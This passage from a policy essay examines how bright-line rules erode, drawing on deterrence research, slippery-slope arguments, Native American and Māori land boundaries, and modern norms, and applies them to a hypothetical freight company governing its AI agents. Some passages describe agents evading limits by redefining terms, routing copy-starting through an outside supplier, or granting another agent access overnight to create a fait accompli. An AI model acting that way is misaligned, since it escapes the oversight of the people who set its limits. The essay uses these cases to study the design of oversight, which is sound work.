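In a second study, 74 people approved or rejected estimates for twelve rounds and then had to make their own, which earned money only if it was within 10 percent of the true amount. People who had seen the estimates climb gradually guessed $11.14 on average, while those who had seen them jump guessed $10.23. The gradual climb seemed to have changed how much money people thought was in the jar, as well as which estimates they would approve.

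These results are now weak evidence. Max Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original finding. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for their joint papers, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Gino became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure in 2025, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). That followed accusations about data in other papers, and she has denied wrongdoing.

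The failed replication leaves open whether people notice gradual change as easily as sudden change, so anyone who claims they don't needs other evidence. A separate paper, *The Slippery Slope* (2015), studied people's own cheating. According to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants cheated at twice the rate of the others if their opportunities to cheat began small and gradually grew. But a bright line depends on other people catching the person who misbehaves, which that result does not address.

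The case for bright lines doesn't depend on this effect, because a board could read an accurate report on every exception and still grant too many. The families on the flood plain hide nothing from the government, and the city's voters know they are adding recording to the cameras.

### Getting past a line without asking

People can also make a line meaningless without asking for an exception, by redefining its terms. David Manheim, writing about red lines for AI, retells an old joke about a reservoir with a sign that says "Do Not Drink Below This Line". Whenever the water gets too low, the people in charge move the sign down five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". At the freight company, an engineer might point out that the agents aren't starting copies at night, only resuming sessions that staff started last week. This might be true of the first few cases. If the managers accept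 this argument, they will have no exception to record, because on paper nobody has crossed the line.

People can also do as much as possible just below the line. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which gives anyone with something to hide a reason to make several deposits of $9,500. Congress responded by making it a crime to split up transactions to avoid the report. A court has to judge the depositor's purpose in each case, but the bank still has a simple number to apply. States do this too. An article in War on the Rocks describes repeated probes of the alliance with South Korea, calibrated to minimize the chance of crossing the allies' lines for retaliation.

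The boldest method is to take the forbidden step and leave the other side to decide whether to reverse it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that someone imposes without permission, in the hope that the adversary will relent rather than escalate. He compares three ways for an armed robber to get a wallet. The robber can shoot the owner and take it, threaten to shoot unless the owner hands it over, or, as in a fait accompli, grab it and bet that the owner won't attack him to get it back. *Salami Tactics* defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis.

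States have used the method often. Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, in a study quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018). His earlier dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that states gain land this way far more often than by threatening a neighbor until it cedes some. By 2018 he had counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only one, in the Falklands, had led to war. He adds that no outside country had fired a shot in the previous century to defend the victim of such a seizure. His latest book covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the description at Sanctum Books. A notice from the Dickey Center, *Dan Altman* (2026), reports that the book finds small seizures have persisted since 1945 while large conquests have become rarer.

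Altman thinks challengers look for weaknesses in a line that let them advance without openly attacking anyone. He identifies four, and the freight company's rules could have any of them.

- An arbitrary line has no better claim to its position than others nearby. The limit of fifty lines of code was like this.
- An imprecise line leaves doubt about where it runs, as a rule about "minor" repairs would.
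- An incomplete line leaves a way around. If the rule stops agents from starting copies but says nothing about the outside supplier, an agent can ask the supplier's software to start them.
- An unverifiable line is one that people can cross without anyone being able to prove it. A rule on copies means little if nobody keeps a list of those that staff have started.

The Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, one of Altman's case studies, shows how an incomplete barrier fails. The Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. It could have stopped aircraft only by shooting at them, so the Western powers supplied West Berlin by air.

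Altman's main statistical finding is that two-thirds of all land seizures since 1918 targeted a gray area, meaning either an island awkwardly placed between two countries' core territories or an ambiguous stretch of border. Measuring how much protection a clear border gives would also require knowing what share of all borders were gray. That share is probably much less than two-thirds, in which case clear borders did discourage seizures. But a third of the seizures targeted neither kind of gray area, so clear borders evidently didn't prevent every seizure.

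Altman writes that a clear declaration is "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as a small garrison that an invader cannot avoid fighting. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, also warn that an adversary can ignore redlines, though they don't think governments should stop drawing them.

An AI system could create a fait accompli without meaning to. Suppose an agent at the freight company breaks the rules at two in the morning by giving another agent access to clear a stuck job. By nine o'clock, forty other jobs depend on that access. The safety officer can still enforce the rule, but doing so would now break those jobs. A tripwire here would be software that suspends both agents as soon as one gives the other access, before any other job depends on it.

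### Treating one exception as all of them

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has studied how people keep rules they are tempted to break, most accessibly in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He starts with evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently, so that a small reward looks better than a larger, later one only when the small one is close. Suppose a drink tonight is worth 6 to a man and a clear head tomorrow is worth 10, and he divides each value by one plus the number of days he must wait. The drink counts for 6 and the clear head for 5, so he drinks. Tomorrow night's drink, however, counts for only 3 today, and the clear head after it for 3.3. Over four nights in a row, the drinks add up to 12.5 and the clear heads to about 12.8, so he will stay sober if he chooses for all four nights at once, even though he would drink if he chose for tonight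 alone.

In Ainslie's account, people link such choices by treating each one as evidence about the rest. If the man drinks tonight, he has little reason to believe that he will refuse tomorrow, when he will be in the same position, so he also loses his confidence in all the later sober mornings. That prospect deters him only if he counts tonight as an ordinary night, and since he wants the drink, he will look for reasons to call it special. A rule against drinking at all leaves him less room for such excuses than a rule against drinking too much.

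Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) applies similar reasoning. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him one percent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi could do a great deal of good with the money, and one percent seems a small change. But the Gandhi who considers a second pill minds murder slightly less than the one who considered the first, and each further pill weakens his reluctance again. Alexander advises refusing the first pill, or else choosing a stopping point beforehand and attaching a penalty to passing it. He calls such a stopping point a Schelling fence because, like a focal point, it has to stand out, or a later Gandhi will argue for one a little further along.

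People watching a company also learn from the exceptions it grants. Suppose the freight company's staff think there is a 5 percent chance that their managers are soft and will keep granting exceptions until there have been twenty. They think firm managers would grant a request like the one in December one time in ten, and soft managers would always grant it. If the managers say yes, the staff should raise their estimate to about 34 percent. Refusing becomes the better choice when the chance of exceptions continuing to twenty reaches 1 in 12. The staff's estimate was below that threshold before the decision and is about four times the threshold afterward, so the sales staff have good reason to start promising deliveries that will need more exceptions.

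The same reasoning can lead people to abandon a line after a single breach. Ainslie warns that people who rely on strict personal rules may treat one lapse as proof that the rule has failed, like a dieter who eats one cookie and then finishes the box. A company could react the same way to breaking its own rule. Specifying in the rule what happens the day after a breach would help, because people could then take a prompt return to the line as a sign that it still holds.

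### When the exception is right

The calculation that favored refusing the first exception is sensitive to its assumptions. If running on meant ten exceptions instead of twenty, the company would end up only 1 behind, and refusing the first would be better only if the chance of running on were above two in three. Suppose instead that the first exception is worth 10 because the delivery is insulin for a hospital and no engineer can get to the office. Stopping at five then leaves the company 11 ahead and running on to twenty leaves it 13 behind, so refusing is better only if the chance of running on is above 46 percent. Granting an exception for insulin is also weaker evidence of how firm the managers are, because firm managers would have granted it too.

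Predictions of a slide often turn out wrong. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article on slippery slopes, claims only that accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next, though they may still be unlikely to. Opponents of assisted dying have long predicted that any law permitting it would widen. Oregon has permitted it since 1997 and still limits it to people whom doctors expect to die within six months, though it has relaxed some procedural requirements. Canada legalized it in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, then dropped that condition in 2021 after a Quebec court struck it down. People still dispute whether the Canadian change was a slide or a correction.

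Fear of a slide can also do harm. In what Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency, a modest step that would be best for everyone fails because some of its natural supporters fear where it will lead. A company that never made exceptions would lose the 2 it could have gained by stopping at five, along with the insulin delivery.

Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how many cases will come up. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and one hour to apply, and a standard takes no time to write but six hours to apply. The rule saves five hours a case, so it makes up its writing time after twenty cases. If only three cases come up, the standard takes less time overall. Kaplow also notes that a rule need not be simple. Someone who finds a rule too crude may need a more detailed rule, with the hospital deliveries written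 in, rather than a standard.

This calculation changes if managers judge worse under pressure than when they wrote the rule. Suppose a wrong decision does harm equivalent to losing 2,000 hours, and the standard produces one more wrong decision in every twenty cases than the rule does. The standard then loses an average of 100 extra hours per case, which makes the rule worthwhile from the first case unless its own mistakes, such as forbidding harmless things, do nearly as much harm. So a bright line makes most sense where a mistaken permission would be very harmful and the people deciding will be strongly tempted to grant it. At the freight company, a rule on who can delay a stop order might qualify, but a rule on who approves the color of the booking page almost certainly would not.

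Standards can also be unstable. Volokh observes that an intermediate position may collapse because it is burdensome to administer. He notes that the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of ending the exception that lets governments ban obscene material, partly because judges found the obscenity test so hard to apply. A company that replaced its rule on copies with case-by-case review might find after a few months that nobody had time for the reviews.

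### Amending the rule

People can oppose exceptions to a rule without opposing changes to it. An exception settles one case, while an amendment rewrites the rule for every later case, through a procedure set before the dispute arose.

At the freight company, the manager on duty could grant an exception at eleven at night because forty trucks were waiting. She would be deciding under pressure, for people she works with, and the rule would read the same afterward but be weaker against the next request. Under the amendment procedure, the same problem would go to the board with ninety days' notice. That would be too late to help the forty trucks, so the board would have to decide what rule it wanted for next year. It might let an agent start a copy to replace one that has crashed, but in no other case. The safety officer could still check that rule each morning against a list of crashes. The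 company would gain some of the benefit of the exceptions, and the new rule would still limit the kind of copying allowed rather than the number of copies.

An amendment can also make people more willing to accept a modest change. Volokh discusses constitutions as a way to avoid the inefficiency caused by fear of a slide. If gun owners knew that a constitution firmly ruled out confiscation, some might be less afraid of registration. Similarly, a security officer who would never accept a one-night exception might support the rule about crashed copies if she trusted that only the board could widen it and that she would have ninety days to object.

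The procedure only helps if it is harder to use than asking for an exception. Congress has raised or extended the US debt ceiling dozens of times since 1960, usually as the government approached it. Each time it changed the law by a proper vote, but a limit that legislators move whenever they reach it works much like a series of exceptions. The freight company's ninety-day notice period guards against this. The first emergency will probably come in December, so the directors will want to look closely at any clause that lets the chief executive waive the notice period in an emergency.

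## Did displaced societies have lines of their own?

The freight company is made up, but whole peoples have lost control of their countries in small steps. In North America and New Zealand, settlers gained land through thousands of purchases, farms and minor trespasses, few of which seemed worth a war at the time. They may have succeeded because the people they displaced had no focal point, so there was never a day when everyone knew it was time to resist. If so, those societies lacked a bright line, and people worried about AI could hope to do better by drawing one.

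Several well-documented cases don't fit this explanation. Native American nations and Māori tribes drew very clear lines, told the other side about them, and sometimes killed their own people for breaking them. The lines produced considerable resistance, but none held permanently.

### The Ohio River

The encroaching side drew the first line in this story, as a limit on itself. In October 1763, soon after Britain acquired France's claims to the interior of North America, George III issued a proclamation forbidding colonists to settle beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic. It also banned private purchases of Indian land. Only the Crown could buy, and only at a public meeting with the nation concerned. Settlers could tell which side of the line they were on by which way the streams ran.

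Britain kept few soldiers on the frontier, however, and many influential colonists were investing in western land. Troops sometimes burned squatters' cabins, but the squatters came back. In 1767, George Washington privately called the proclamation a "temporary expedient" to quiet the Indians and asked a surveyor to pick out good land for him beyond the line. The next year, British officials moved the line west to the Ohio River. At Fort Stanwix, in New York, the Iroquois sold them a claim to Shawnee hunting grounds south of the river without the Shawnees' agreement.

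The nations north of the Ohio adopted the river as their boundary, though they had not drawn that line themselves. In 1786 their confederacy asked the United States to keep its surveyors off "our side of the Ohio River", in a message reproduced in The American Yawp's *A Confederation of Native peoples seek peace with the United States, 1786*. By then American officials had already obtained treaties ceding land north of the river, and in 1788 settlers founded Marietta there. The line was a generation old, and its defenders were already asking for the removal of people who had crossed it.

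The confederacy backed the request with force. Its warriors killed more than 600 American soldiers in one morning in November 1791, and two years later the government sent three commissioners to offer money for peace. The commissioners agreed that the Ohio had once been the boundary, according to a summary in the Papers of the War Department's *Speech Regarding Possession of Land and Past Treaties with Indian Confederacy*. But they argued that later treaties had ceded land beyond it and that they could not remove the settlers living there.

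The National Humanities Center's *Negotiations between the Western Indian Confederacy & U.S. Commissioners* includes the confederacy's reply of 13 August 1793, which bears the marks of sixteen nations, from the Ottawas near the Great Lakes to the Creeks in the South. The nations said that the few people who attended the earlier treaties had gone to make peace and signed out of fear. They said they had no use for money, so the government should give it to the settlers, who must be poor to live in such a dangerous place and would gladly take it and leave. If the commissioners accepted the Ohio as the boundary, the nations would believe they meant to do justice; otherwise, there was no point in meeting. Three days later the commissioners declared the negotiation over.

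The confederacy's leaders were less united than the reply suggests. Joseph Brant, a Mohawk leader, had urged them to accept a boundary along the Muskingum River, a tributary of the Ohio, which would have conceded some land that Americans had already settled. Having such a clear line was a real drawback here, because the nations had insisted on the Ohio for years and a retreat to one of its tributaries could easily have looked like the first of many. But flexibility probably would not have saved them. John Graves Simcoe, who governed neighboring Upper Canada for the British, had written two months earlier that neither the commissioners nor the American general, Anthony Wayne, expected peace. He thought Americans generally regarded the mission as a formality before the destruction of the Indians. Simcoe was not a neutral observer, but Wayne did attack the following year.

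Wayne's army defeated the confederacy at Fallen Timbers on 20 August 1794, then burned villages and cornfields within range of the guns of a British fort, whose garrison did nothing. In an order congratulating his troops, Wayne wrote that the Indians must now see that Britain had neither the power nor the inclination to protect them. In the Treaty of Greenville in 1795, the confederacy gave up its claim to the Ohio River boundary.

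### Tecumseh's rule

The Ohio nations already understood the danger of separate deals, and had told the Americans that no sale of their land would be binding without wider agreement. *Indian Council refuses to meet U.S. Commissioners*, in the Papers of the War Department, records their complaint in 1793 that a few chiefs had nevertheless ceded an immense country. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh built a second confederacy around the same rule, holding that the land belonged to all the nations in common and so no nation could sell any of it alone.

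By then much of the land was gone. In 1809 William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, acquired another 3 million acres by treaty at Fort Wayne, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1809*. Tecumseh confronted him the next summer. In the version of the speech from Harrison's records, published as Tecumseh's *Speech at Vincennes*, he accused the Americans of taking tribes aside and advising them not to join a union of tribes. According to a fuller text, Tecumseh's *Address to Governor William Henry Harrison*, a few people made the sale under threats from a chief named Winnemac. The Americans then took the treaty to the Weas, who felt too few to refuse. This is close to the strategy in Weingast's game, where the ruler buys one group's silence with part of what he takes from another.

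Suppose each of ten nations has a 20 percent chance in any given year of having leaders who are willing to sell land, and that the nations decide independently. If a buyer can deal with any nation separately, the chance that he finds at least one seller is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If everyone honors Tecumseh's rule, all ten must agree, and the chance falls to 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, because a threat or a famine could push several nations to sell at once, but the rule would still have made buying land much harder.

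Tecumseh tried to close off some ways around the rule. He refused presents, because the Americans might later claim to have bought land with them. He told Harrison that his followers wanted to take power from the village chiefs who made the sales, and would punish any chief who proposed another. But he could not make Harrison accept the rule. It applied to nations that had joined the confederacy, and Harrison could deal with the ones that hadn't. The most famous wording of the rule, that no part of the people may sell land "even to each other, much less to strangers", comes from *Tecumseh to Governor Harrison at Vincennes*, in a 1906 collection of orations, and may not be his exact words.

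Harrison refused to return the land. The introduction to Tecumseh's *Speech to William Henry Harrison* recounts that US troops attacked and defeated the Shawnees at Prophet Town in the fall of 1811. Tecumseh, who had been away seeking allies in the South, fought alongside the British in the War of 1812. After he died in battle in 1813, his confederacy fell apart.

### A death penalty for selling land

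The Cherokees had a government that could turn such a rule into law. In 1817, representatives of fifty-four towns agreed that a new standing committee could not bind the nation on its common land without unanimous consent, according to the Cherokee Phoenix, the nation's newspaper. An older, unwritten law punished unauthorized land sales with death. In 1807, Cherokees killed a chief named Doublehead, who had profited from land cessions.

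On 26 October 1829, the Cherokee council put the death penalty for unauthorized land sales in writing. According to the Cherokee Phoenix's *Cherokee Laws*, anyone convicted of agreeing to sell national land to the United States without the council's consent would be put to death. Any circuit judge could call a court to try the case, and any citizen could kill the accused if he resisted or fled. Anyone who made an unauthorized treaty on another subject would receive a hundred lashes. No treaty would bind the nation unless the council ratified it and the principal chief approved it.

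This was close to a complete bright line. The council had defined the forbidden act and said who must respond to it, and the nation had a lawful way to sell land if it wanted to. A breach would also not be hard to detect, since the United States could hardly take possession of land under a treaty without revealing the treaty.

The law came late, though. A generation earlier, Cherokee delegates had complained in Philadelphia that settlers had crossed the ridge that marked the Cherokee boundary, in a speech the Cherokee Phoenix later printed. By 1829 the nation had ceded most of its original territory, and Georgia was claiming authority over much of the rest. The record at Justia shows that Georgia indicted a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for living on Cherokee land in July 1831 without the governor's permission. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory,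 but Georgia and President Andrew Jackson kept pressing the Cherokees to leave.

In December 1835, a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty at New Echota without the council's authority. The treaty gave up all the nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and territory in the West. The signers believed removal was coming anyway and later terms would be worse. The council rejected the treaty, and the principal chief, John Ross, sent Washington a protest with more than 15,000 signatures. The Senate still ratified the treaty, though one vote fewer would have defeated it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokees out, and thousands died in the camps and on the journey west.

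The threat of death did not stop signers who knew the law well. Major Ridge had helped kill Doublehead, and Elias Boudinot had edited the *Cherokee Phoenix* when it printed the 1829 law. In June 1839, other Cherokees killed both men and Ridge's son John on the same day, without a trial, for selling the land, but the United States kept it. *The Cherokee Nation of Indians*, an 1887 history at Project Gutenberg, covers further political murders and feuds between the factions before a treaty in 1846.

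### The Mangatāwhiri stream

Māori were in a much stronger position when British colonization began. New Zealand had about 2,000 permanent European residents in 1840 and perhaps 70,000 Māori, according to NZHistory's *A line in the sand*. The Treaty of Waitangi, signed that year, made the Crown the only lawful buyer of Māori land. This could have protected the owners from speculators, but the government used its monopoly to buy aggressively. Its officials discussed sales in open meetings at first, but by the late 1840s they were making secret deals, sometimes with people who did not represent all the owners.

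Opponents of land sales found it hard to agree on a line. At a meeting in 1849, described in NZETC's *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, many members of the Ngāti Ruanui tribe wanted to ban sales made without the tribe's general consent, but others insisted on doing as they pleased with their own land. NZHistory says that meetings in 1854 resolved to keep all the land within certain boundaries, on pain of death. O'Malley (2010), in *Te Rohe Potae Political Engagement, 1840-1863*, is more cautious. He cites the historian Keith Sinclair, who found no credible evidence for the "land league" that colonists believed had come out of one such meeting, and notes that the meeting apparently ended without a clear consensus. Opponents did kill five men near New Plymouth in August 1854 for trying to sell land.

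Farther north, the Waikato tribes made the Mangatāwhiri stream their boundary. O'Malley quotes a missionary's testimony that a meeting in 1852 set this line and forbade Europeans to buy land in Waikato. By 1858 Europeans outnumbered Māori, and that year supporters of a movement to unite the tribes made Pōtatau Te Wherowhero their king. According to the preamble to the New Zealand Parliament's *Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act 1995* (1995), chiefs who joined pledged their land to him and gave up ultimate authority over it. Government agents could therefore no longer get the land by winning over one chief at a time.

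The movement did not aim to drive out all settlers. At a large meeting in 1856, according to an official's report that O'Malley cites, its supporters discussed stopping land sales while encouraging Europeans to rent grazing land from the chiefs. When one speaker called for getting rid of Europeans altogether, another man quietly walked around the house blowing out the candles. Everyone understood that he was showing them what they would lose, and the speaker sat down to laughter.

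The colonial government saw the movement as a challenge to the Queen's authority. In 1860 Governor Thomas Gore Browne forced through a land purchase at Waitara, in Taranaki, that only a minority of the owners supported. War followed, and fighters from across the Waikato tribes went to help the owners who had refused to sell. Browne's successor, George Grey, built a military road toward Waikato and a large fort on the north bank of the Mangatāwhiri stream, as near to the boundary as he could get without crossing it. By then the stream was an *aukati*, a line that no one should cross, between land under the government and land under the king. According to Te Ara's *Waikato tribes*, King Tāwhiao, who had succeeded his father in 1860, had warned that war would follow if British forces crossed it.

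Grey and his council had decided to invade Waikato by 24 June 1863. *The Invasion of Waikato and the 9 July 1863 Proclamation* (Unsettling, 2025) quotes the government's order that Māori living between Auckland and the stream swear allegiance and hand over their arms, or else go "beyond Mangatawhiri". Grey was using the tribes' own line to separate his subjects from his enemies. British troops crossed it on 12 July. O'Malley found that officials were still drafting the ultimatum to the Waikato chiefs after the crossing, although it was dated 11 July, so the chiefs had no chance to comply. Grey intended to conquer Waikato and had no hope of taking a little land without a fight, so the invasion was not a fait accompli of the kind Altman describes.

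The crossing was unmistakable, and it brought the resistance Tāwhiao had promised. But the movement had fewer than 5,000 part-time fighters, who had to supply much of their own food, while Grey eventually had about 16,000 imperial and colonial troops, according to NZHistory's *War in Waikato*. The fighting in Waikato lasted until April 1864. The government then confiscated about 1.2 million acres. It later returned roughly a quarter, mostly to people who had not fought for the king. In the 1995 act, Parliament acknowledged that the invasion and the confiscation were unjust.

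The defeated tribes withdrew south to what is now called the King Country and maintained a new aukati at its border. British troops did not try to cross this one. It lasted twenty years, according to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown. In the 1880s the government negotiated permission to build a railway through the district, then brought in a land court that gave individuals separate titles, against the residents' wishes. Once a buyer could approach owners one by one, the aukati gave the land little protection. The government began buying aggressively in 1890, and by 1905 Māori had lost a third of the district, more than 640,000 acres.

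### Which of these failures could a better line have cured?

These cases show that some displaced societies had focal points. They don't show that most did, because a people that drew a line and defended it is more likely to appear in the records than one that never did. The Ohio nations and the Cherokees had lost large areas of land before they settled on the lines described here, so the lack of an agreed line may have mattered more in those earlier years.

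An earlier line might have helped a good deal. In 1840 Māori outnumbered European residents by about 35 to 1, and a ban on land sales backed by most of the tribes would have been very hard to break. By 1863 Māori had to defend the same ban against an army. But few chiefs had reason to want a ban in 1840, when settlers seemed most useful. O'Malley writes that people at first saw land transactions as a way to strengthen their communities, and only later as a threat.

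A better line could have solved only part of the problem of separate deals. The Cherokees already had rules about who could sell land and how, and they punished people who broke them. But nothing on the American side stopped the Senate from ratifying a treaty that the Cherokee council had rejected. A rule about sellers needs a matching rule about buyers, and somebody able to enforce it. The 1763 proclamation allowed only the Crown to buy land, and only in public, but the Crown had neither the soldiers nor, in the end, the will to enforce this. In New Zealand, the Crown was the only lawful buyer and abused that position.

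Better wording would not have saved Waikato in 1863. The boundary was a stream everyone knew, and the king had said what would happen if troops crossed it. Fallen Timbers was similar. A line can show people when to fight, and perhaps bring more of them to the battle, but these lines could not make up for the difference in strength once the other side had decided the land was worth a war. The line at the King Country probably held longer partly because the government had already taken the fertile land it wanted most and had less to gain from another invasion.

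### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The freight company's managers most resemble the people who sold land. They hand over their authority one permission at a time, as the signers at Fort Wayne handed over land, and for reasons that make sense to them. If one company refuses to let its agents start copies of themselves, customers who want such agents can look for one that allows it. An AI company that sets limits for itself resembles the British Crown in 1763, which had to enforce its line against its own subjects.

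The parallel with the armies is much weaker. People today own the computers on which AI systems run and can cut off the electricity, so they do not start out facing a stronger army. The freight company also decides how many agents it runs, whereas Māori had no control over how many ships left Britain. In that respect, people who want to draw lines for AI are better placed than Māori were even in 1840, as long as they act while they can still manage without the systems.

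The settlers also wanted the land, and many of their leaders had planned for years to get it. The freight company's agents need not have any such aim. Managers granted each new permission to get trucks out on time, so they could withdraw any of them without a war if they accepted slower service. Refusing would therefore do them much less harm than it did the Cherokees or the Waikato tribes. But there may also be no hostile party for people to unite against, as sixteen nations did in 1793.

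Finally, these peoples could see when someone had crossed their lines. People would notice an army marching over the Mangatāwhiri. A crossing can be harder to notice with AI, because an engineer can give an agent a new permission by changing one setting in a file that hardly anyone reads.

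## Which lines drawn by states have held, and which have eroded?

The Ohio nations and the Waikato tribes drew lines against opponents who could overpower them. Many lines in modern politics apply to more evenly matched parties, or to the government that drew them, so their success depends less on military strength. Five of these have records worth comparing: the norms against using poison gas and nuclear weapons, the fourteen-day limit on growing human embryos in a laboratory, the European Union's limit on budget deficits, presidential term limits, and the United States' 2012 warning to Syria about chemical weapons.

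Comparing these lines requires knowing how sharp each one was, whether outsiders could detect a breach, who had to respond, how much anyone stood to gain by crossing it, and what happened.

### Gas and nuclear weapons

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use. Both sides held large stocks during the Second World War, but the main European armies never used it against one another in battle. Schelling doubted that the protocol explains this restraint. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he wrote that it only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to. The threat of retaliation with gas enforced it. In 1943, for example, the United States shipped mustard gas to the Italian port of Bari in case Germany used gas first.

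Schelling also thought the line's simplicity helped, because "no gas" was the one limit that each side could expect the other to think of. A limit that allowed some gas, perhaps only against soldiers or only by an army on the defensive, might have suited both sides. But they would have had to agree on how much gas, where and in what circumstances, with hardly any communication and perhaps no second chance if one side misjudged what the other would accept.

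The restraint did not protect people who could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered people with gas in its camps on an enormous scale.

The European armies also had only modest reasons to use gas on each other. It worked best against soldiers in trenches, and in a war of movement it would have hampered the attackers too. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded assessment of using gas on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. The line was tested that summer, but the planners didn't expect to gain much by crossing it.

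States' restraint in using nuclear weapons is harder to explain away. Governments have built about 125,000 warheads and used two in war, both in August 1945. Fear of retaliation in kind can't be the whole reason, because the United States had no nuclear rival until 1949. It later fought North Korea and North Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons, though they did have a nuclear-armed ally.

American leaders did not always treat the line against using nuclear weapons as fixed. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. By 1964 President Lyndon Johnson insisted that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" (quoted in Levine's account of a lecture by Schelling). Johnson pointed out that no nation had used one for nineteen years. That record had become a reason for continued restraint,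 since a nation that broke it could not restore it.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald goes further and argues that nuclear first use now carries such a stigma that the norm works like a taboo. If she is right, people who hold the taboo should not change their minds easily when the costs and benefits change, as Washington Monthly's *Americans don't think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo* (2011) explains. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a survey experiment in which Americans chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike, with varying odds of success for each.

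Support for the nuclear strike increased when it had the better chance of success. It increased further as that advantage grew, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where is the nuclear taboo* (2011), which discusses an early version of *Atomic Aversion*. The paper's published abstract concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and mostly considers whether they would be militarily useful.

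Later surveys in the United States and India asked about nuclear use by other countries. Schwartz (2024) quotes a Cold War document predicting that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while people in allied countries would be more likely to doubt that it was just. But in the surveys, Schwartz reports in Lawfare, people were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used nuclear weapons than when their own government did. Between 37 and 54 percent approved of foreign use. He cautions that none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

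These results count against the idea of a taboo more than the idea of a bright line. Lawyers, Guns & Money notes that most of the people who still preferred the conventional strike said they were worried about setting a dangerous precedent and did not object on moral grounds, so they seem to have valued the line itself. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, who do not order nuclear strikes. The same article observed in 2011 that virtually nobody in either party in Washington talked seriously about using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran, although some policymakers fifty years earlier had thought preventive nuclear war a good option. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a reply to this work, accepts that the research has produced impressive evidence about public attitudes but argues that its theoretical problems make it a poor guide to why governments have not used nuclear weapons.

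### The fourteenth day

When the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in England in 1978, the country had no law about what scientists could do with an embryo in a laboratory. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed letting them study an embryo for up to fourteen days. Parliament made this limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Under the rule, nobody may grow an embryo in the laboratory beyond fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025). The streak is a visible band of cells that marks the future axis of the body.

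Warnock knew that a limit other than 14 days could have worked for embryo research. She denied that her committee had picked the number at random, but she defended it mainly as enforceable. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses the laboratories and can inspect those records, and exceeding the limit is a crime, so scientists who might want more time can't extend the limit themselves.

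For its first quarter-century, nobody was able to break the rule. That changed in 2016, when teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for twelve or thirteen days. The embryos still seemed to be developing when the researchers destroyed them to comply with the limit. The Verge Today's *Cambridge rockefeller university human embryo study ethics limit* quotes a commentary published with the studies, in which three supporters of embryo research wrote that the rule had been effective "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it" and called for people to reconsider it.

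The first formal loosening came five years later, in 2021, when the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) removed the growing of embryos past fourteen days from its list of prohibited activities. It also encouraged countries to discuss the limit with the public. The ISSCR's guidelines influence laboratories and journals in many countries, but they do not override national law, so British researchers still had to stop at fourteen days.

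In 2024 the HFEA itself recommended an extension. Under the proposal described in BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, researchers could apply to continue past day fourteen, with each case judged against a standard, but day twenty-eight would be a fixed rule. Parliament would also have to remove or change the reference to the primitive streak, because otherwise the law would still stop the work at about the same point. The new limit could also have a visible marker, since the neural tube, which later forms the brain and spinal cord, closes at around that time. An extract in Briefly's *Human embryo research* calls this a clear cut-off point.

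In *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research, while others accept the present limit but want scientists to learn more from the first fourteen days before asking for longer. The campaign group Right To Life UK complains that the regulator ignored overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so their answers don't measure public opinion, but the complaint raises a fair question about who should decide to move such a line.

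The HFEA cannot change the limit alone, and Parliament has not acted so far. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on medical ethics, is reviewing the limit, and the HFEA's *Authority papers* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the expected date of the Council's report. In early December, the Council's *Public dialogue* still described it as an open question whether the limit should be revisited.

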